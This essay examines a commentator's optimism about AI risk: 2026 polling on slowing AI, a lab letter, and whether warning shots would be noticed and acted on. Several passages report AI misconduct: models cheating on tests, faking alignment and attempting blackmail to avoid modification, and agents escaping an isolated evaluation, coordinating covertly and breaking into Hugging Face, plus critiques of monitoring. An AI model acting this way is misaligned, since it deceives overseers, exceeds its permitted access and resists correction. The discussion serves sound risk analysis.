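Çelebi (2026) reported a higher figure, 71%, from a YouGov poll for The Economist in May 2026. Because the samples differ, the rise since 2023 is approximate, but the 2026 results agree closely enough to show that the institute did not invent the public's unease. Majorities in both parties share it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) put the September figure at 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

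CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That is closer to pacing than to the halt the institute had called for.

### Two meanings of "competitive pressure"

Whittemore took the July 2026 signatories' phrase "competitive pressure" to mean a prisoner's dilemma, but he expected people who don't follow AI to hear that the companies did not want to stop making money while everyone else was still making it. He thought they would see the letter as the industry asking the government to stop it because it could not stop itself, and would call that a cop-out. He had seen the same reaction whenever Altman or Amodei listed the dangers of AI on television and then said that somebody else, or China, would build it anyway. He said the vast majority of people find this answer "completely unacceptable".

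The two readings overlap more than he allowed. Money is a large part of what a company loses by slowing down alone. Tegmark said in 2023 that a lab that paused would lose to its competitors and that its chief executive would "be replaced with someone who doesn't want to pause". So outsiders who suspect a financial motive are partly right, but they miss the other reason companies don't slow down alone, which is that it would do little to slow the field.

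Evidence about how people hear the phrase "competitive pressure" is indirect. Gallup found in 2026 that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, 41% had no trust at all. People this suspicious will probably hear the phrase the way Whittemore feared.

But people who distrust the companies also have a reason to want someone else in charge. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, the top answers were international scientific organisations and national regulators, and the companies building it came fourth. In separate research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, Gallup found that majorities favoured government regulation and cooperation between countries. Many people may therefore resent the labs for asking and still want the government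 to agree. They might have been no happier with Whittemore's alternative, which was for the heads of the labs to take the first steps themselves.

Whittemore overstated how much people dislike the argument about China. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 60% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and only 17% called it a bad one. For superhuman AI, the figures were 59% and 19%. But people do seem to give competition less weight than safety when they have to choose. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing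 with China.

### Whether the benefits must outweigh the risks

Whittemore also said that, for most people, the only acceptable reason to keep building something as risky as AI is that its benefits "dramatically outweigh" the risks. In his view, they don't think anyone has the right to build it if it isn't going to make the world better.

Polls leave little doubt that the industry has not persuaded most people that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but how many remain unpersuaded depends on the question. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reported a March NBC News survey in which 57% of registered voters said the risks outweigh the benefits and 34% said the opposite. In *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), Verasight also let respondents say they neither agreed nor disagreed; 35% agreed that the benefits were greater, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. When Gallup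 let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer and only 9% said it does more good.

None of these pollsters asked what would make it acceptable to build AI, which is what Whittemore's claim is about. If most people applied his rule strictly, Gallup's 9% would imply overwhelming demand for a ban, but only 17% of Bryson Gillette's respondents said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and only 30% said the same of superhuman AI.

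The same poll suggests that people want proof of safety more than a promise of larger benefits. Since 83% of respondents already considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, a lab that answered its critics by promising more cures would be repeating what most people believe. Yet 57% thought developers should never build it or should wait until they could show it was safe and controllable. Most of that group, 40% of all respondents, chose to wait.

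## Whether people would notice the danger in time

Whittemore ended his episode on "Pacing the Frontier" fairly positively, though he disliked the letter's tactic and distrusted the government its signatories were appealing to. He thought the quarrel over the letter was good news because it supported what he called in his newsletter the "longest-running objection" to talk of existential risk.

### The sleepwalking argument

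Whittemore expected that, as AI developed, there would be moments that made more and more people take notice and get involved, and he thought 2026 had been full of them. Anthropic's model Mythos, for example, had drawn serious attention from Washington, and there were now a great many AI bills and proposals, though he left open whether any were good. He said people who warn of existential risk had always assumed that humanity would "sleepwalk into disaster" and wake up one day to find it had lost control. He never found this realistic, and said they gave people no credit for being able to work things out before matters got too bad.

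His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Alarming events will happen before AI does irreversible harm.
2. A growing number of people will notice them and understand what they mean.
3. Those people will act.
4. The worst outcomes are therefore less likely.

The first three steps depend on one another. Suppose a serious warning comes in time with probability *a*, people recognise it with probability *b* if it comes, and they then do enough to prevent disaster with probability *c*. If nothing else would prevent the disaster, the risk falls by the fraction *a* × *b* × *c*. If all three are 0.8, an invented value, the product is 0.512 and the risk roughly halves. If *c* is 0.2 and the others stay at 0.8, the product is 0.128 and about 87% of the risk remains. So Whittemore could be right about the warnings and still have little reason for optimism if people respond badly.

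Whittemore compared the letter to talk of a stock market bubble in AI. He often finds that talk annoying, but he has argued that it makes a catastrophic bubble much less likely because so many people are looking for the first sign that demand or financing is about to fail. He "begrudgingly" saw the letter the same way. He thought its existence, and even the acrimony around it, showed that people were taking part in what happens next, and that this should create "immense" optimism.

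The comparison with financial bubbles is weaker than it sounds. Worried investors can shrink a bubble slightly by selling shares or refusing loans, but worried citizens can do nothing comparable about AI, and a worried lab that stops alone mostly loses ground to its rivals. Bubbles can also keep growing after public warnings. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and technology shares kept rising until March 2000. Investors who lose money in a crash can be more careful next time, but an AI disaster might leave nobody to learn from it.

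Whittemore was also wrong to say that the warnings "always" left out people waking up to the danger. Two weeks earlier, in *AI Optimism vs. AI Pessimism* (2026), he had summarised *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that he called "doomer fanfiction". In his summary, US officials recognise the danger in February 2027, when they see how well a new model can hack. They consider nationalising the company that made it, but China steals the model first.

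### What he covered between 2023 and 2024

Whittemore often returned to existential risk in the show's first two years. On 6 May 2023 he covered the departure from Google of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had begun to warn about this risk. According to the episode notes of The AI Daily Brief, on 9 July he read out a Guardian article on five ways AI might destroy the world, with contributions from Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Bengio. On 13 March 2024 he compared a US-funded report that called for drastic measures with the media coverage of it, in an episode whose title included "Why the Media Loves the AI Extinction Narrative". The 24 May episode, *The Big Shift in AI Safety Discourse*, started from a Bloomberg column that declared AI safety dead. Two weeks later he discussed a call from current and former lab employees for a "right to warn" the public.

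The notes list his subjects but hardly any of his arguments. The March 2024 title implies that he thought the press was too fond of extinction stories, a different complaint from the sleepwalking argument, though compatible with it. So although he described the objection as an old one, the notes do not show when he first made it.

By 14 July 2026, two weeks before the 2026 letter, he was already more hopeful about the debate. He said in The AI Daily Brief that since the launch of ChatGPT the conversation had moved at almost every turn towards more nuance, more humility and more interest in the facts. He thought the 2023 pause letter had so little resonance because the risks it described were plainly disconnected from what GPT-4 could do. "Nothing much came" of the pause movement, he said, except a group of dedicated adherents. This fits rather well with his later argument, because if events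 are what alert people to danger, a letter that comes before those events will mostly be ignored.

### Whether a warning could come before the decisive failure

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in September 2025, restates the central claim of Yudkowsky's 2023 op-ed, that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* summarised the book as saying humanity's fate will be sealed before people realise what is happening, which is very close to the picture Whittemore objects to.

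*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, answers "Maybe". It lists several warnings from before August 2025: models had cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their developers' aims, and tried blackmail in laboratory tests to avoid being modified. But it argues that a superintelligence would give no warning, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last second. Any useful warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker system. It also argues against expecting damage to grow in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

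Their second point is that AI developers cannot learn from a failure by tracing its cause, because training produces a model whose inner workings nobody designed. Developers instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. By contrast, when fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, and to see that the pure oxygen atmosphere had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares argued that developers get no retries with superintelligence, so anything they have not learned by then will come too late to use.

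Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky of confusing two claims, in remarks quoted in a discussion of *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. The first is that the first critical attempt has to succeed, and the second is that nobody can learn anything from failures before it. The first may be true even if the second is false. Christiano expects experiments and ordinary trial and error to teach researchers a good deal. The dispute therefore depends on how much a dangerous AI will resemble the weaker ones people have already studied, and nobody can settle that by looking only at the weaker ones.

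Soares gave a reason to expect a poor resemblance in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Evolution selected humans for having children, and for most of history they looked well suited to it, until they invented birth control. An observer of early humans could not have told whether they wanted offspring or only wanted things that usually led to offspring, because they would have behaved the same way in either case. Similarly, one would expect a chatbot to be helpful whether or not its developers have succeeded, and only the unusual cases help to tell the difference. If Soares is right, a year without alarming incidents offers little reassurance.

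None of this refutes Whittemore, though. His argument requires only that a weaker system frighten people enough to stop or slow down before somebody builds superintelligence, even if nobody learns how to make it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could happen, but they disagree with him mainly about how people would respond to a warning.

### Whether people recognise a warning

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that a warning works only if it comes early enough to act on, makes a strong impression, happens suddenly and is at least partly unexpected. If the change is gradual, people may get used to each small step.

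The year's most serious test came shortly before the July letter, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Whittemore thought the break-in was the main reason for the letter, or one of the main ones. It was sudden and surprised people whose job is to prevent such things, but it is less clear whether it made a strong impression on anyone else. Sam Altman, whom Whittemore quoted, said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that he was a little surprised more people didn't feel the same.

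It also exposed a weakness in the second premise, because at first nobody noticed. Whittemore told his listeners that the agent had escaped containment unobserved and spent days loose in Hugging Face's network. He spoke of one agent, as the companies' own accounts had led people to believe. Only an outside investigation established that hundreds were involved, and that finding came out after he had drawn his optimistic conclusion.

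METR raised a more general doubt in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophe by pursuing their own aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

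This is a bigger problem for Whittemore than the book is. He expects ordinary people to notice danger, but they depend on a few companies to look for it and tell them. And if the risk is low only because the models' abilities are limited, it won't stay low as they improve.

On the other side, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that humanity had met the existing warnings with a "collective shrug", but events in 2026 have supported Whittemore's view on this more than theirs. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* that the White House, which had not been keen on regulation, had begun to consider oversight of the most advanced models, apparently because of recent advances in AI. By November, the Center was also reporting that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who back AI regulation.

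### Whether noticing leads to action

The 2023 letter is the obvious counterexample. It drew attention around the world and no lab paused. Whittemore could answer that a letter is somebody's opinion about a danger, whereas his argument is about events. But events can fail too. Yudkowsky and Soares point to COVID. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about leaks from laboratories and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Then millions died in a pandemic that a leak might have caused, and most countries still did not ban the riskiest work. (A note to the same page allows that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.)

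A shock can also lead people to act on the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials who already wanted to topple the Iraqi government used an attack by a group based mainly in Afghanistan as their excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each party to use an AI disaster in a similar way, to justify what it already wanted. Something similar happened within days of the Hugging Face incident. A Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, had helped the company defend itself, and Whittemore reported that critics of Dario Amodei used this to argue for making such models widely available. The signatories of the July letter took the same week's news as a reason to prepare for a slowdown.

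The authors also see a hopeful side to the Iraq example. They want governments to prepare before the next warning, because a crisis is most useful to people who already have a plan. "Pacing the Frontier" had the same purpose, though Soares thought the statement much too soft. That purpose makes the statement better evidence for Whittemore's optimism than the loud argument he cited. The argument shows that people are aware of the danger, but tools for slowing AI would let them act on it.

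The clearest case of a company acting on a warning came in September. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. All three premises held in this case: there was a warning, the people responsible noticed it, and they gave up a product in response. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

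It was still a small act compared with what the July signatories had in mind. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, and no other lab had to wait. Withholding a release also does nothing about models that a company uses only internally. One such model, which OpenAI had never intended to release, was involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

Governments have been slower. The order that the White House was considering in the spring would not have required testing before release, and the main bills in Congress had not become law by early December. Whittemore rightly took the number of proposals as a sign that people were paying attention. But his third premise depends on some of them taking effect before the next serious failure, and he gave no reason to expect this.

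### Whether the argument makes people relax

If enough people believe that others will recognize the danger in time, fewer will make the effort themselves. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes how its writer once reasoned this way. The writer saw how fast AI was improving but was not too concerned, assuming that some warning would come and politicians would then legislate. The writer now doubts that society can still hear such warnings, partly because the quality of public information has declined. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise fear that people will treat each alarm as a reason to wait for a clearer one.

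Whittemore called people participants, and he was hopeful because they were arguing and organising. He did not tell anyone to relax, but one of his claims gives people a reason to. His claim that public argument lowers the risk encourages them to keep arguing, while his claim that sleepwalking into disaster "was never realistic" suggests they can leave it to someone else. The first claim is plausible. The second is true only as long as many people doubt it, because those who believe it may stop arguing.

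His view also depends on people he has little patience with. He finds people who look for signs of a bubble annoying, but admits that they make the market safer. On 14 July he dismissed many of the experts who sign AI petitions as bloggers "spinning science fiction into prophecies of AI doom". By his own reasoning two weeks later, they were doing useful work. Some had spent years describing AI systems that would escape their developers' control, and when this happened on a small scale that July, there were already people who could recognize it.
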